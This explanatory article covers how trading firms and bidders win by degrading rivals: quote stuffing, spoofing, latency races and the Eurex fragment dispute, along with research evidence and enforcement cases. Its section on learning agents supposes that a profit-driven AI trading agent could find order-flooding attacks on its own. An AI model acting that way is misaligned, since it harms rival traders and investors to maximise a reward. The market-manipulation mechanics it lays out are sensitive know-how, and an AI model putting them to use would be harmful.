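# Winning by degrading rivals in algorithmic markets and auctions

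## How electronic markets and auctions work, and when harming a rival pays

Computer programs place most of the orders on the world's large stock and futures exchanges, as well as the bids in online advertising auctions and in auctions that run on blockchains. These programs compete for prizes that only one of them can have, such as a share offered at an out-of-date price or a slot on a web page. A program can win because it reacts faster or estimates the value of the prize better. It can also win because its rivals' messages arrive late, their price information is false, their bids never reach the auction, or their money has run out.

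Here, a rival is any other participant whose loss or delay can benefit the attacker, even if the two never trade with each other. In an infrastructure attack, a participant wins by impairing the systems a rival depends on, such as a network, an exchange gateway, a data feed, or the space in a blockchain's next block, rather than by offering a better price or making a better forecast. Whether such an attack is possible and worthwhile depends largely on how the market's underlying systems work.

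### The path of an order

If a firm wants to buy 100 shares of a London company at £12.34, its program sends the exchange a limit order, a message that gives the stock, price, quantity and direction (buy or sell). The exchange keeps unfilled limit orders in a limit order book, which ranks them by price and then by time of arrival, so if two buyers offer the same price, the earlier one trades first. A trade happens when a new order meets the price of an order already waiting on the other side. Firms can cancel a waiting order at any moment. For fast traders, cancelling matters as much as buying, because if an order is still waiting after the news has changed, the first trader to reach it can profit from its outdated price.

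The firm's computer probably sits in the same building as the exchange's. Firms pay for this arrangement, known as co-location, because it shortens the time an order takes to arrive. A signal takes 49 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel through ten kilometres of optical fibre, according to Loveless's *Barbarians at the Gateways*, a former high-frequency trader's account of the technology. The order crosses the exchange's network to a gateway, a computer that checks that the message is valid and within the firm's risk limits and translates it into the exchange's internal format. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) describes the next steps at the London Stock Exchange. A sequencer merges the traffic from many gateways into a single queue for each stock. The matching engine, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, takes messages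 from that queue one at a time. The results then go out as private replies to the traders concerned and as a public data feed to subscribers.

Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, normally sends out the public message about a trade before it notifies the firm that made the trade, so the rest of the market can learn of it first. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives a median lead of 7.5 microseconds for futures trades. Each subscriber to the public feed runs a program called a feed handler, which does a little work on every message to rebuild the order book.

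Queues form wherever messages arrive faster than the next stage can take them. Eurex's gateways can accept about 8,000 messages per millisecond from the network, but the entrance to the matching engine passes about 500, and the engine matches about 300. At that rate, each message occupies the engine for a little over three microseconds, so a burst of 1,000 messages would take more than three milliseconds to clear.

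Latency, the delay between an event and a participant's reaction reaching the exchange, decides who trades. When the price of a stock-index future moves in Chicago, offers to trade related shares elsewhere become out of date. Fast firms send orders to trade against these stale offers while the firms that posted them try to cancel. The firm whose message the exchange handles first wins, and the rest receive a notice of failure. Ordinary market data omit those failures, so nobody had measured the races properly until Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London exchange's full message records for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They found 537 races a day in the average FTSE 100 stock, about one a minute. The most common margin between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds.

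Going by the Eurex figures, that margin is the time the matching engine spends on two or three messages. The measurements come from different exchanges and are ten years apart, so the comparison holds only for scale, but at that scale even a very short queue in the wrong place can lose a trader the race.

The fastest firms are also running out of legitimate ways to get faster. Deutsche Börse keeps the cables of co-located customers so nearly equal in length that signal times on any two differ by at most 1.75 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). In its most active products, around ten participants react within about 43 nanoseconds of the fastest time the exchange's own equipment allows. A firm in that group has little left to gain from better hardware and would gain far more by slowing the others by a microsecond.

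### Four things an attacker can impair

A rival's *processing and network capacity* is the most obvious target. Exchanges usually put several customers on one gateway, since a separate machine for each would fill a large data centre, and Loveless warns that one client's extreme load can slow another client's cancellations. Themis Trading's *Quote Stuffing The Gateway* (2014), a broker's angry blog post, quotes a 2013 regulatory filing in which the American exchange DirectEdge offered customers private gateways at $5,000 a month for a pair of servers. One benefit DirectEdge listed was protection from a firm that deliberately caused "a surge in message traffic".

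An attacker can instead feed a rival misleading information without impairing its machines. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders intending to cancel them before they fill. These orders suggest demand that does not exist, and programs that forecast prices from the order book respond to it.

*Access to the auction* matters most when there is a deadline and limited room for bids. On a blockchain, a bid is a transaction that counts only once it is included in a block, and each block has limited space. If other transactions fill the blocks until the auction closes, higher bids can't get in, and a bid of almost nothing that is already in a block can win.

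Finally, a bidder can attack a rival's *budget*. An advertiser typically sets a maximum price per click and a daily spending limit, and once it reaches that limit, its advertisements stop appearing until the next day. A bidder who uses up the rival's limit with worthless clicks in the morning faces one fewer competitor in the afternoon. Like spoofing, this harms the rival without making its systems fail, so it is a broader kind of harm than an infrastructure attack.

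### Outrunning a rival and harming one

*Need for Speed?* (Menkveld and Zoican, 2014) opens with a joke told among high-frequency traders, the firms whose programs react in microseconds or less. Two traders on safari meet a hungry lion, and one starts putting on running shoes. When the other objects that nobody can outrun a lion, the first replies, "I only need to outrun you."

One workable test of whether an action harmed a rival's ability to compete is whether, without it, the rival's messages would have arrived sooner, its data would have been more accurate, its bid would have been admitted or its money would have lasted longer. A trader who only becomes faster does not harm a rival in this sense, because the rival can still perform as well as before, even if it now loses.

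Losing money is not part of the test, because traders can also lose money when others are simply faster, without anyone attacking them. In February 2010, for example, the Nordic exchanges of NASDAQ OMX cut their latency from 2.5 milliseconds to 0.25 and introduced co-location. Menkveld and Zoican found that high-frequency market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) then lost more to traders who traded at their quoted prices after news. This cost rose by 2.11 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from 0.39. In response, the market makers widened the gap between their buying and selling prices by 32%, which ordinary investors paid.

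Some conduct falls between outrunning rivals and degrading them. Eurex's network switches start to forward a message before all of it has arrived, and the first bytes reserve a place in the queue. This rewarded speculative triggering, in which a firm starts to send an order before it knows whether it will want it, then completes or spoils the message after reading more of the incoming data. The firm is trying to outrun its rivals, but according to Deutsche Börse, messages sent only to reserve priority also put a high load on the trading system, which everybody shares. Intent is also hard to infer from the traffic in quote stuffing, the sending and cancelling of very many orders in a short time. Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness point out in *Quote Stuffing* that two trading algorithms that keep reacting to each other without settling down can produce the same sort of burst by accident.

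### When an attack pays

A simple inequality helps to sort the cases. It is an illustration and comes from no published source. An attack pays when

(p1 − p0) · V > C + q · F

where p0 is the attacker's chance of winning without the attack, p1 its chance with the attack, V the value of the prize, C the cost of attacking, q the chance of punishment and F the penalty.

The London races give a realistic value for V. A single race was worth about £2 on average, which would hardly justify an attack, but there were about 71,000 races a day across the FTSE 350 index, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021), a short summary of the study. That makes the daily prize roughly £142,000. The other inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a firm wins 20% of this money honestly and 25% when it slows its rivals, so the attack brings in 0.05 × £142,000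 = £7,100 a day. Suppose also that the attack costs £1,100 a day and carries a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a £2 million penalty. The right-hand side is then £1,100 + £2,000 = £3,100, and the firm gains £4,000 a day on average by attacking. If the daily chance of the penalty rises above three in a thousand, the attack loses money.

So small changes in q can matter more than large fines. There is a hint of this in the London data. The exchange's gateways take slightly different amounts of time to process a message, and a firm could in principle exploit this by sending copies of one order through several gateways. Aquilina and colleagues looked for signs that firms were doing so and found none. Their best guess is that the exchange would easily detect it.

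Flooding has a difficulty that C does not show. Messages in a shared queue delay everything behind them, including the attacker's own next order. If both firms lost the same number of microseconds, the attacker would have paid for a flood that did not change who wins. To gain, the attacker must lose less time than its rival. Its usual advantage is that it knows which messages to ignore. Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness cite the explanation that other traders have to process the whole volume while its sender does not. If a rival's feed handler takes one microsecond to read a message properly, twenty meaningless orders put the rival 20 microseconds behind a firm that recognises the orders as its own and skips them. In London, a delay of 5 to 10 microseconds would usually have been enough. A separate route can give the attacker the same advantage, as in Loveless's example of a client that overloads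 one gateway and can still use another.

The inequality leaves out the possibility that rivals also attack. Suppose two equally good firms split a daily prize of 100 evenly. An attack costs 10, including expected penalties, and a firm that attacks alone wins 70% of the prize. If both attack, the effects cancel and they still split the prize evenly.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B attacks |
|---|---|---|
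| **Firm A holds back** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 30, B gets 60 |
| **Firm A attacks** | A gets 60, B gets 30 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A earns 10 more by attacking, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore attack and earn 40 each, when they would have earned 50 each if neither had attacked. Honest investment in speed can have the same structure. In a University of Illinois report, finance professor Mao Ye calls the speed race below one millisecond a "purely positional game", in which a trader's payoff depends on its speed relative to the others.

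The table describes a single day, but real firms compete repeatedly. Six firms won 82% of the London races, and in a group that small, fear of retaliation might lead them all to hold back. But a victim can retaliate only if it works out who slowed it down, and public data feeds generally do not name the sender of an order. A regulator who can see the names can deter firms more easily, since adding more than 10 to the expected penalty makes holding back the better choice in both columns.

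### Raising rivals' costs, and sabotage in contests

Economists wrote about this kind of conduct long before high-speed electronic trading. The standard reference, *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), compares it with predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up and hopes to recover the money afterwards. Predatory pricing is a doubtful strategy because the losses come first, the larger firm bears more of them, and the later profits may never arrive. A firm that raises its competitors' production costs gains at once, even if they stay in the market, because they cut back and it can raise its price or its market share. Doing so can cost the firm little. The paper's example is a mandatory product standard that shuts rivals out and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

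Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Raising costs is profitable for the dominant firm if

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) · εs))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). σ is the dominant firm's market share, and ε and εs are the sensitivity of demand and of the small firms' supply to price. If the dominant firm has half the market and both sensitivities equal 1, the right-hand side is one third, so the strategy pays as long as the dominant firm's average cost rises by less than a third as much as the small firms' marginal cost.

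As with the shared queue, a measure that hurts every firm can still be profitable for the firm it hurts least. One of the cases Salop and Scheffman discuss is an industry-wide wage agreement, which raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines. The argument also applies to trading firms, although they are not dominant manufacturers and cannot simply raise prices. In a later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies*, Salop and Scheffman (1987) found that such strategies do not necessarily require market power in the classical sense. The early theory focused on costs that grow with output, but Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, extend the idea to fixed costs. DirectEdge's private gateway would be an example, since a firm that fears message floods can buy protection for $60,000 a year, however much it trades.

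Research on contests inside companies explains why races in particular tempt firms to harm their rivals. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, asked why employers so often keep pay differences small when this might disappoint their best workers. He argued that when pay depends on how workers compare with one another, a worker can get ahead by doing well or by making a colleague do badly, and smaller pay differences weaken the temptation to harm colleagues. The rewards in a latency race are about as unequal as they can be, since the winner takes everything and a firm that comes second by five microseconds gets nothing.

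The laboratory tournaments in *Sabotage in Tournaments* support Lazear's mechanism. Both effort and sabotage were higher when the gap between the prizes was larger. Participants also did less damage when the instructions explicitly called it "sabotage". For people, C evidently includes some discomfort at doing something with an ugly name, which a program that only maximises trading profit doesn't feel.

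### Learning agents

The discussion so far assumes that somebody thought of the attack, but a learning agent might find one that nobody had thought of. A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour to raise a measured reward, a number chosen by its designers, such as the day's trading profit. Some learning agents are reinforcement learners, which try actions and repeat those that scored well. Others are built on language models and may be able to write and run their own code. An agent's action space is the set of actions it can take. For a simple trading agent, it might contain only buying, selling and cancelling at various prices, but that is enough to send large numbers of orders and withdraw them.

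If the reward is profit, a pound earned because a rival was slow counts the same as a pound earned from a good forecast. The reward therefore includes the full left-hand side of the inequality, as well as fees and the effect of any delay the agent inflicts on itself. It includes the expected penalty, q · F, only if someone punishes the agent during training or writes the penalty into the reward. The agent must also be able to discover the effect during training. A flood of orders can slow rivals on a real exchange, where messages queue, but not in a simulator that handles every message instantly, so no amount of training in that simulator would teach an agent to send one for that purpose.

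## Quote stuffing on American stock exchanges

By 2010, traders on American stock exchanges were complaining about bursts of thousands of orders that vanished almost as soon as they appeared. *Quote Stuffing* cites Sean Hendelman, chief executive of T3 Capital, who said that people were relying on price quotes and "the data is not real". He worried that orders nobody meant to fill would give a false picture of supply and demand. A burst can do harm even if nobody believes the orders, because computers still have to process them, which causes congestion. Quote stuffing is an infrastructure attack when somebody causes that congestion on purpose.

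### How a burst makes prices stale

Messages that arrive faster than a machine can process them wait in its buffer, which is memory set aside for them. Suppose a machine can process 500 messages per millisecond and normally receives 300. A trader then adds 400 per millisecond for ten milliseconds. The machine falls behind by 200 messages every millisecond, so at the end of the burst 2,000 messages are waiting, and a new one has to wait four milliseconds. Clearing the backlog takes another ten milliseconds, and until then anyone who depends on this machine sees old prices. If the buffer fills, the machine starts to lose messages.

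American share trading relies on a shared system of this kind, the Securities Information Processor (SIP). Several exchanges trade the same shares, so the SIP collects their quotes and publishes the highest bid and the lowest offer. A trading venue must either send an order to the exchange with the best price or offer the customer something better. High-frequency traders buy data feeds directly from the exchanges and calculate the best prices themselves rather than wait for the SIP. *Quote Stuffing and Market Quality* (Gao and Mizrach, 2017) cites research showing that, for active stocks, the two versions of the best price differ several times a second, usually for one or two milliseconds.

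A firm with newer prices than the SIP's can profit from the difference. Suppose the SIP shows a best bid of $20.00 and a best offer of $20.02 for a stock, but the actual bid and offer have just dropped to $19.98 and $20.00. Some private venues, known as dark pools, trade at the midpoint of the SIP's prices, which is still $20.01. A fast firm can sell 1,000 shares there at $20.01, buy them back on an exchange at $20.00, and make $10 before fees.

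In January 2017 the American securities regulator, the SEC, reached a $22.6 million settlement with Citadel Securities, a market maker that handled about 35% of American retail investors' share orders. According to Gao and Mizrach, the firm's strategy exploited differences between SIP prices and the more accurate direct feeds. The case did not involve a flood of messages.

A firm that causes a delay has the further advantage of knowing when it will start. But the burst can make money only if the price moves during those four milliseconds, because otherwise the old price is still right. Stuffing should therefore be most profitable when the sender has reason to expect a move, such as a change in the Chicago futures price that has not yet reached shares, or when bursts cost so little that the sender can keep trying. The exchange that receives the flood may also fall behind other exchanges, which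 gives the sender another price difference to trade on.

Stale data can lead even a large professional firm to trade at the wrong prices. At 10 a.m. on 3 March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced an interest rate cut, and the news, with no attacker involved, set off price updates faster than Citadel Securities could process them. The firm's safety checks compared incoming options orders with out-of-date prices and let them through. Nasdaq's *Letter of Acceptance, Waiver and Consent* (2021), a disciplinary settlement with the firm, records that six of the resulting trades on Nasdaq's options market were later cancelled and ten were repriced.

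### The channel test

*The Externalities of High Frequency Trading*, a University of Illinois working paper by Jiading Gai, Chen Yao and Mao Ye, describes a way to look for quote stuffing without knowing who sent the quotes.

Nasdaq split its stocks over six data channels, in alphabetical order of ticker symbol. Each channel worked independently, so a flood of messages about one stock could delay messages about the other stocks on its channel but not those on the other five. A firm could therefore slow its rivals in one stock by sending useless orders in any stock on the same channel. If firms were doing this, message traffic in stocks that share a channel should rise and fall together.

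Traffic in all stocks does that to some extent, since big news affects the whole market. The test has to separate this common movement from anything peculiar to the channel. In simplified form, it fits an equation like this one:

m = a + b · M + c · K + e

Here m is the number of messages about one stock in a short period, M is the number across the market, and K is the number about the other stocks on its channel. The constants a, b and c are estimated from the data, and e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If channels don't matter, c should be close to zero.

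Gai, Yao and Ye found abnormally strong common movement within channels. A discontinuity test, which uses the fact that stocks next to each other in the alphabet can be on different channels, supported the result. So did a difference-in-differences test, which compares the change in one group with the change in another.

The test is useful because Nasdaq grouped the stocks alphabetically, for technical convenience. Message traffic for oil companies rises and falls together because the oil price affects them all, but their names are scattered across the alphabet. It is hard to think of an economic reason why a stock's traffic should follow that of companies whose names start with nearby letters, but only within the same Nasdaq group.

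Messages on the same channel could also move together for technical reasons that don't involve an attack. A trading firm might divide its own computers along the same lines as Nasdaq's channels, so that a fault in one machine would disturb all the stocks on one channel. Or a channel might back up for ordinary reasons, and programs that trade its stocks might all replace their orders after detecting that their prices are old. The test measures how messages move together, but not how long any rival had to wait, and it can't identify the senders or their profits. It is therefore good evidence that sharing a channel mattered, but weaker evidence that somebody was exploiting it.

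The same paper examined two technical upgrades that took trading speeds from microseconds towards nanoseconds. Cancellations per execution rose from 26 to 32. Spreads (the gap between the best buying and selling prices) did not narrow and trading volume did not grow, while short-term volatility rose and traders offered fewer shares in the order book. These results are consistent with faster machines allowing more stuffing, but equally consistent with market makers using them to withdraw outdated orders more often. They are therefore better evidence that the extra speed did not benefit investors than that anyone was jamming the exchange.

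### How common the bursts were

Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness found bursts of quoting on every trading day of 2010, and over 74% of the securities listed on American exchanges had at least one that year. During these bursts, the numbers of new and cancelled orders rose sharply, while the orders became smaller and lasted less time. Most bursts took place on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), Arca, Nasdaq and BATS.

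Gao and Mizrach followed about 7,000 ticker symbols on Nasdaq from 2008 to 2016. They first picked out high-frequency messages, which they defined as messages that follow an earlier one about the same order within 50 milliseconds. They then counted a quote-stuffing event in a stock if three things were true of a given minute:

- The number of high-frequency cancellations was at least 30 standard deviations above its average for the same minute over the previous 22 trading days.
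- There were at least 500 such cancellations.
- Reuters had published no news about the stock on that day, the day before or the day after.

For example, if a stock normally had 40 cancellations in the minute starting at 11:15, with a standard deviation of 30, it would need 940 to qualify.

Even with this high bar, they found an average of 673 events a day in 2008. The average peaked at 917 a day in 2011, spread over 273 symbols, then fell to 664 in 2012. From 2013 to 2016 it was roughly 200 a day, about 30% of the 2008 level, in an average of 85 symbols. A burst on both the buying and the selling side counts twice, so the number of separate incidents was somewhat lower. Even at the peak, only about one in 5,800 combinations of stock, minute and side of the order book had an event.

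Gao and Mizrach connect the fall after 2011 with a decline in high-frequency trading's share of the market. Part of the fall may also come from their definition, which compares each stock with its own recent past. If somebody stuffed a stock at the same time every day for a month, the average would rise and later bursts might no longer count. Ordinary cancelling increased, though, from 28 cancellations per execution in Nasdaq's feed in 2008 to 84 in 2013. The counts stop in 2016, so they are a poor guide to current stuffing.

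### Prices and trading during a burst

Both studies found that markets worked worse during bursts. Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness report lower liquidity (it became harder to trade without moving the price), higher trading costs and more short-term volatility. Gao and Mizrach compared the minute after each burst with the same minute on the previous day. The median spread on Nasdaq rose from 20.0 to 23.4 basis points, an increase of 3.4 cents on a $100 share. The changes were much larger in the worst cases and also appeared on exchanges other than the one with the burst.

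The table gives the 90th percentile for each measure, the level that only a tenth of cases exceeded. All figures are in basis points.

| Exchange | Price range, day before | Price range, after burst | Spread, day before | Spread, after burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | 43.0 | 111.4 | 121.4 | 154.6 |
| NYSE | 32.0 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 67.4 |
| Arca | 46.6 | 110.8 | 145.6 | 190.2 |
| Amex | 98.9 | 260.6 | 279.9 | 332.1 |

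These comparisons can't establish causation. A large investor selling in a hurry could set off a burst of cancellations and widen the spread at the same time on several exchanges, and Reuters might not report it.

Trading volume rose on all four exchanges during the floods, though it should have fallen if they simply blocked everyone. It also rose in 98 extreme events with more than 100,000 cancellations in a minute. High-frequency traders took a larger share of the volume on Nasdaq. In 2011, for instance, the 90th percentile of their share rose from 42% to 63%. Trading away from the exchanges, in dark pools and inside brokers' own systems, roughly doubled.

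Gao and Mizrach suspect a strategic motive, and the pattern is what we would expect if fast firms were trading against slower ones with old prices. I am more cautious about the high-frequency share because of how they measure it.

An execution counts as high-frequency if it comes within 50 milliseconds of the order's previous message. In a hectic minute, more orders will trade that quickly, whoever sent them.

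Gao and Mizrach also tested whether bursts slow the SIP. From August 2015, public data included the time at which each exchange had sent its quote, so they could compare it with the time the SIP published it. For each affected stock and day, they fitted this equation:

delay = α + β₁ · (all Nasdaq messages) + β₂ · (high-frequency messages in the stock, during a burst)

The coefficients β₁ and β₂ give the delay that one extra message of each type adds. On average, it took 80,210 messages across the market to slow the SIP by a millisecond, but only 268 in the stuffed stock. If that is right, a trader could delay the public price of a chosen stock with relatively few messages.

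Quote stuffing may not cause delays as easily as it appears to, for two reasons. First, the burst of quotes had a statistically significant effect in only 11% to 15% of cases, rising to between 26% and 30% for stocks with more than five events in a day. Second, the study measures the longest delay in each minute, so a stock with 5,000 quotes in that minute has many more chances of an unusually long delay than a stock with 50, even if the SIP treats every quote the same. Some of the apparent effect may come from this difference in the number of quotes.

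### Algorithms that chase each other

The accidental bursts that Egginton, Van Ness and Van Ness describe could start with two programs competing for the best bid in a stock. Suppose each will pay up to $10.10. One bids $10.00, the other replaces its order with a bid of $10.01, the first moves to $10.02, and so on. At the limit, one of them drops back to $10.00, and the climb starts again. If each reply takes 180 microseconds, the pair will make about 330,000 cancellations in a minute. Gao and Mizrach found five episodes of about this size in Google's shares on 11 August 2010.

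Market makers can also have good reasons to keep changing their orders. In a model by Shmuel Baruch and Lawrence Glosten, which Gao and Mizrach discuss, orders that last only a moment are a harmless result of market makers managing their risk.

The best way to tell an attack from a chase would be to find out who sent the messages. A chase needs at least two programs, so a burst from a single firm would make a chase less likely, although one firm can run both programs or have one stuck in a loop. An investigator who knew the sender could then check whether it made money during the delay, perhaps in another stock on the same channel, and whether it sent its real orders by a different route. Internal emails and program code would be stronger evidence. Researchers who use Nasdaq's public feed mostly lack this information.

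Public data do include each order's price, which is a useful clue. Two programs competing for the best bid will place their orders close to it, so thousands of orders far from the current price, with almost no chance of trading, are harder to explain as competition.

The channel test is the strongest statistical evidence for deliberate stuffing, despite its technical weaknesses, because there is no obvious reason why two programs competing over one stock would disturb other stocks that merely share its data channel. But the test is far from showing that most of the hundreds of daily bursts were attacks. Higher volatility and wider spreads don't help to distinguish deliberate bursts from accidental ones, since either kind can cause them.

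### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 998.5 points in a few minutes, then quickly recovered most of the loss. The SIP's delays, normally a millisecond or two, grew much longer that afternoon.

Nanex, an American market-data company, studied the message records and suggested that quote stuffing had helped cause the crash. In its account, a surge of quotes overloaded the system that carried NYSE prices. The prices reached the public feed late, but with time stamps that made them look current. Trading programs therefore sent sell orders to the NYSE for high bids that no longer existed. Those orders traded at lower prices and pushed the market down further.

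The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, came to a different conclusion in a joint report that September. They traced the crash to an already unsettled market and to one large investor, which used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The fall spread from futures to shares, and many firms stopped trading. The agencies did not think data delays were the primary cause, but they accepted that delays and doubts about the data had affected how traders behaved.

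The agencies' account of how the crash began is more convincing. The selling they describe started in futures, which trade in Chicago and have their own data feed, so a surge of NYSE share quotes could not have delayed those prices. Panics also generate heavy message traffic. The busiest minute in Gao and Mizrach's data, with more than 8.2 million messages, came on 23 April 2013, when hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report an attack on the White House. The heavy traffic on the day of the flash crash could likewise have resulted from the fall in prices.

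A weaker version of Nanex's idea remains plausible. Late quotes probably made the crash worse for people who relied on the public feed, whether or not anyone caused the delay on purpose.

### The Citadel Securities case

The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that public concern about the practice grew after Michael Lewis published a book on it in April 2014. On 16 June 2014, four exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, imposed an $800,000 sanction on Citadel Securities. The exchanges were Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and two that now belong to Cboe.

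According to Nasdaq's summary of the case, Citadel Securities failed to maintain controls that would check its orders for accuracy, reject duplicates and orders of the wrong price or size, and monitor the level of its message traffic. These failures broke the SEC's market access rule, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to manage the risks of that access. A firm can break the rule without meaning to slow its rivals, and the summary includes no finding that Citadel Securities meant to. The summary therefore doesn't support treating the case as a conviction for quote stuffing.

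An incident at the futures exchange operator CME shows why such a rule is useful. For about a minute on 3 June 2013, Citadel sent unintended orders in a major stock-index future. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* attributes them to a server software fault that resent orders after they had been filled. The orders moved the price, and CME fined the firm $70,000. An outside observer could have mistaken the surge for a deliberate strategy.

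Rules requiring trading controls let an exchange act against a harmful burst of orders without proving intent. But the penalty in the 2014 case was small. According to Melin's *FINRA Fines Citadel As Documents Reveal Extent of Issue*, which relays a Reuters report, the order checks were missing from 18 March 2010 to 8 January 2013. The $800,000 penalty, which covered all the failures, comes to about $1,100 per trading day over that period. If a firm were making money by slowing its rivals, it could treat such a penalty as a modest running cost.

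## Malformed network packets at the Eurex futures exchange

Mosaic Finance, a high-frequency trading firm in Paris, alleges that some of its rivals at Eurex sent millions of broken-off network messages every second to stay a few nanoseconds ahead of everyone else. Eurex replies that its rules allow the practice and that it has found no abuse. Most of the disputed messages never become orders, whereas a burst of quotes consists of real orders, which an exchange can count and trace to their senders. The dispute grew out of speculative triggering, in which a firm sends an order early and may then spoil it. Eurex had already tried to contain speculative triggering in 2020.

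### Starting an order before the news has arrived

Market data reach a trading firm as a stream of bits, and the useful parts arrive at different times. On the 10-gigabit lines that the fastest firms use, each byte takes 0.8 nanoseconds to pass. The data travel in Ethernet frames, which have addresses at the front, the contents in the middle and an error check at the end. Before each frame, the sender transmits a seven-byte preamble, which lets the receiver synchronise, and a one-byte marker, which shows that the frame is about to start.

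Deutsche Börse's March 2025 presentation lists what a firm can learn while a frame is still arriving. The address at the front identifies the data stream. The length, which arrives a little later, shows whether the message reports a trade or just a new order. The price and quantity can take up to 100 nanoseconds to arrive. The fastest firms react within a few dozen nanoseconds of the physical minimum, so a firm that waited for the price would often lose.

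The fastest firms start sending an order when the first bit of market data arrives and keep reading the data while they send. If the data turns out not to be worth trading on, they change the unsent part of the order so that the order can't trade.

Starting first is valuable because Eurex's switches begin forwarding a frame before all of it has arrived. Many firms' lines lead into one switch with a single onward connection, so the first frame to start takes the connection and the others wait for it to pass. A 100-byte frame takes 80 nanoseconds to pass, so a firm that starts one nanosecond late can end up 80 nanoseconds behind.

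Starting a frame costs very little, and firms did it more and more during 2019 and 2020. Deutsche Börse says in its February 2021 presentation that it adjusted its fees for excessive use of the system several times, and that each change helped only for a while. One would expect roughly this from the payoff table for two competing firms, because a firm that cuts back alone saves the fee but loses races to a rival that keeps paying it.

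The unwanted orders slowed other traders down by occupying the switch's onward connection. Many also reached the matching engine, which in January 2021 could handle about 150 messages per millisecond, so each of these delayed every message behind it by almost seven microseconds. The senders may have cared only about their own place in the queue, but their traffic still delayed their rivals' orders.

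### A place to throw unwanted orders

In July 2020 Eurex set aside a range of network addresses where firms could send these orders instead. When anything is sent to those addresses, the first switch deletes it at the port where it arrives. Eurex's *Framework to confine Speculative Triggering* (2020) explains that the exchange had postponed the change because of the extreme market volatility in March, at the start of the pandemic.

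A firm also needs to know early enough that it should discard an order. Eurex therefore began putting flags near the front of its market data to show whether a message reports a trade or a change in the gap between the best buying and selling prices.

In the standard layout of these messages, a firm has read the flags once 24 bytes have arrived, after about 19 nanoseconds. If it started sending its own order when the data began to arrive, it must send the destination address after 38 bytes of the order, or about 30 nanoseconds. That leaves about 11 nanoseconds to choose between sending the order to the exchange and having it discarded. Deutsche Börse's *N7 Network Access Guide* (2025), the technical rulebook for connected firms, lists a discard address for each gateway that produces the same checksum (a number for detecting errors) as the gateway's real address, so the firm can switch addresses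 without recalculating the checksum.

Deutsche Börse said the number of messages reaching its matching engines fell significantly, while the total arriving at the edge of its network did not rise. Eurex later added a flag for trades of a single contract, and firms in several of its main futures then sent far fewer speculative orders in response to those trades.

The discard range removed most of the harm to other firms but left the reward for starting early in place. Eurex also limits how many frames a firm can send on each line, including frames that Eurex discards. On 25 March 2024, it raised the limit from 25,000 to 30,000 frames a second (Eurex, 2024). A second limit of 600,000 frames a minute means a firm can sustain the maximum rate for only 20 seconds in each minute. The per-second limit is about 0.2% of the nearly 15 million minimum-size Ethernet frames that a 10-gigabit line could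 carry each second.

### What Mosaic says its rivals did

Mosaic alleges that some firms avoided the limit by sending incomplete frames. According to *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates*, an article in the trade publication Global Trading, Mosaic says that competitors sent millions of malformed fragments a second over three order-entry lines. The fragments were preambles or headers without the rest of the frame, so the 30,000 limit did not apply to them. Mosaic calls this "corrupt speculative triggering". Eurex prefers "advanced speculative triggering", which was Mosaic's own term before the dispute.

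An ordinary speculative trader waits for the first bit of market data, then has to send eight bytes, the preamble and start marker, before its frame can begin. A firm that is already sending those bytes when the data arrive can go straight on to its order. Global Trading reports a claimed advantage of 3.2 nanoseconds, which is four bytes at 0.8 nanoseconds per byte. A second Global Trading article, *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, reports a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds in Mosaic's laboratory tests, which is all eight bytes. These figures are consistent with the method but don't show that anybody used it.

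A firm would need so many fragments because it can't know exactly when the next piece of market data will arrive, so it has to keep starting frames and abandoning them. Each start lasts 6.4 nanoseconds, so 30,000 a second would take up 192 microseconds of every second, or about 0.02% of the time. To be in the middle of a start even 10% of the time, the firm would need almost 16 million a second. A limit of 30,000 a second would make the method nearly useless if it applied to fragments, unless the firm could predict when data would arrive.

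A lead of 3.2 nanoseconds, the time a signal takes to cover about 64 centimetres of cable, is just enough to keep one message ahead of another in a Deutsche Börse switch. The exchange operator measured how often two messages change places inside one of these switches, and saw it happen only when they arrived within three nanoseconds of each other.

### How good Mosaic's evidence is

Mosaic tried the method itself in ten trading sessions in April and May 2024. It told Global Trading that its orders were first into the book for Dax futures (contracts on Germany's main share index) 28% of the time with the method, up from 7% before.

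These figures come from a litigant and cover a short test by one firm. Eurex had raised the frame limit just before the test, which might have affected the comparison if the 7% came from earlier months. But a 20% increase in the limit, available to everyone, is unlikely to have quadrupled one firm's success. If the figures are accurate, they are good evidence that the method worked.

They are much weaker evidence about who else was using it. The result may even suggest that few firms were. With ten equally fast competitors, each would win about 10% of the races. If most of them already had the advantage, copying it should have brought Mosaic to about that share, but Mosaic won almost three times as much. This comparison is rough because not every firm competes in every race.

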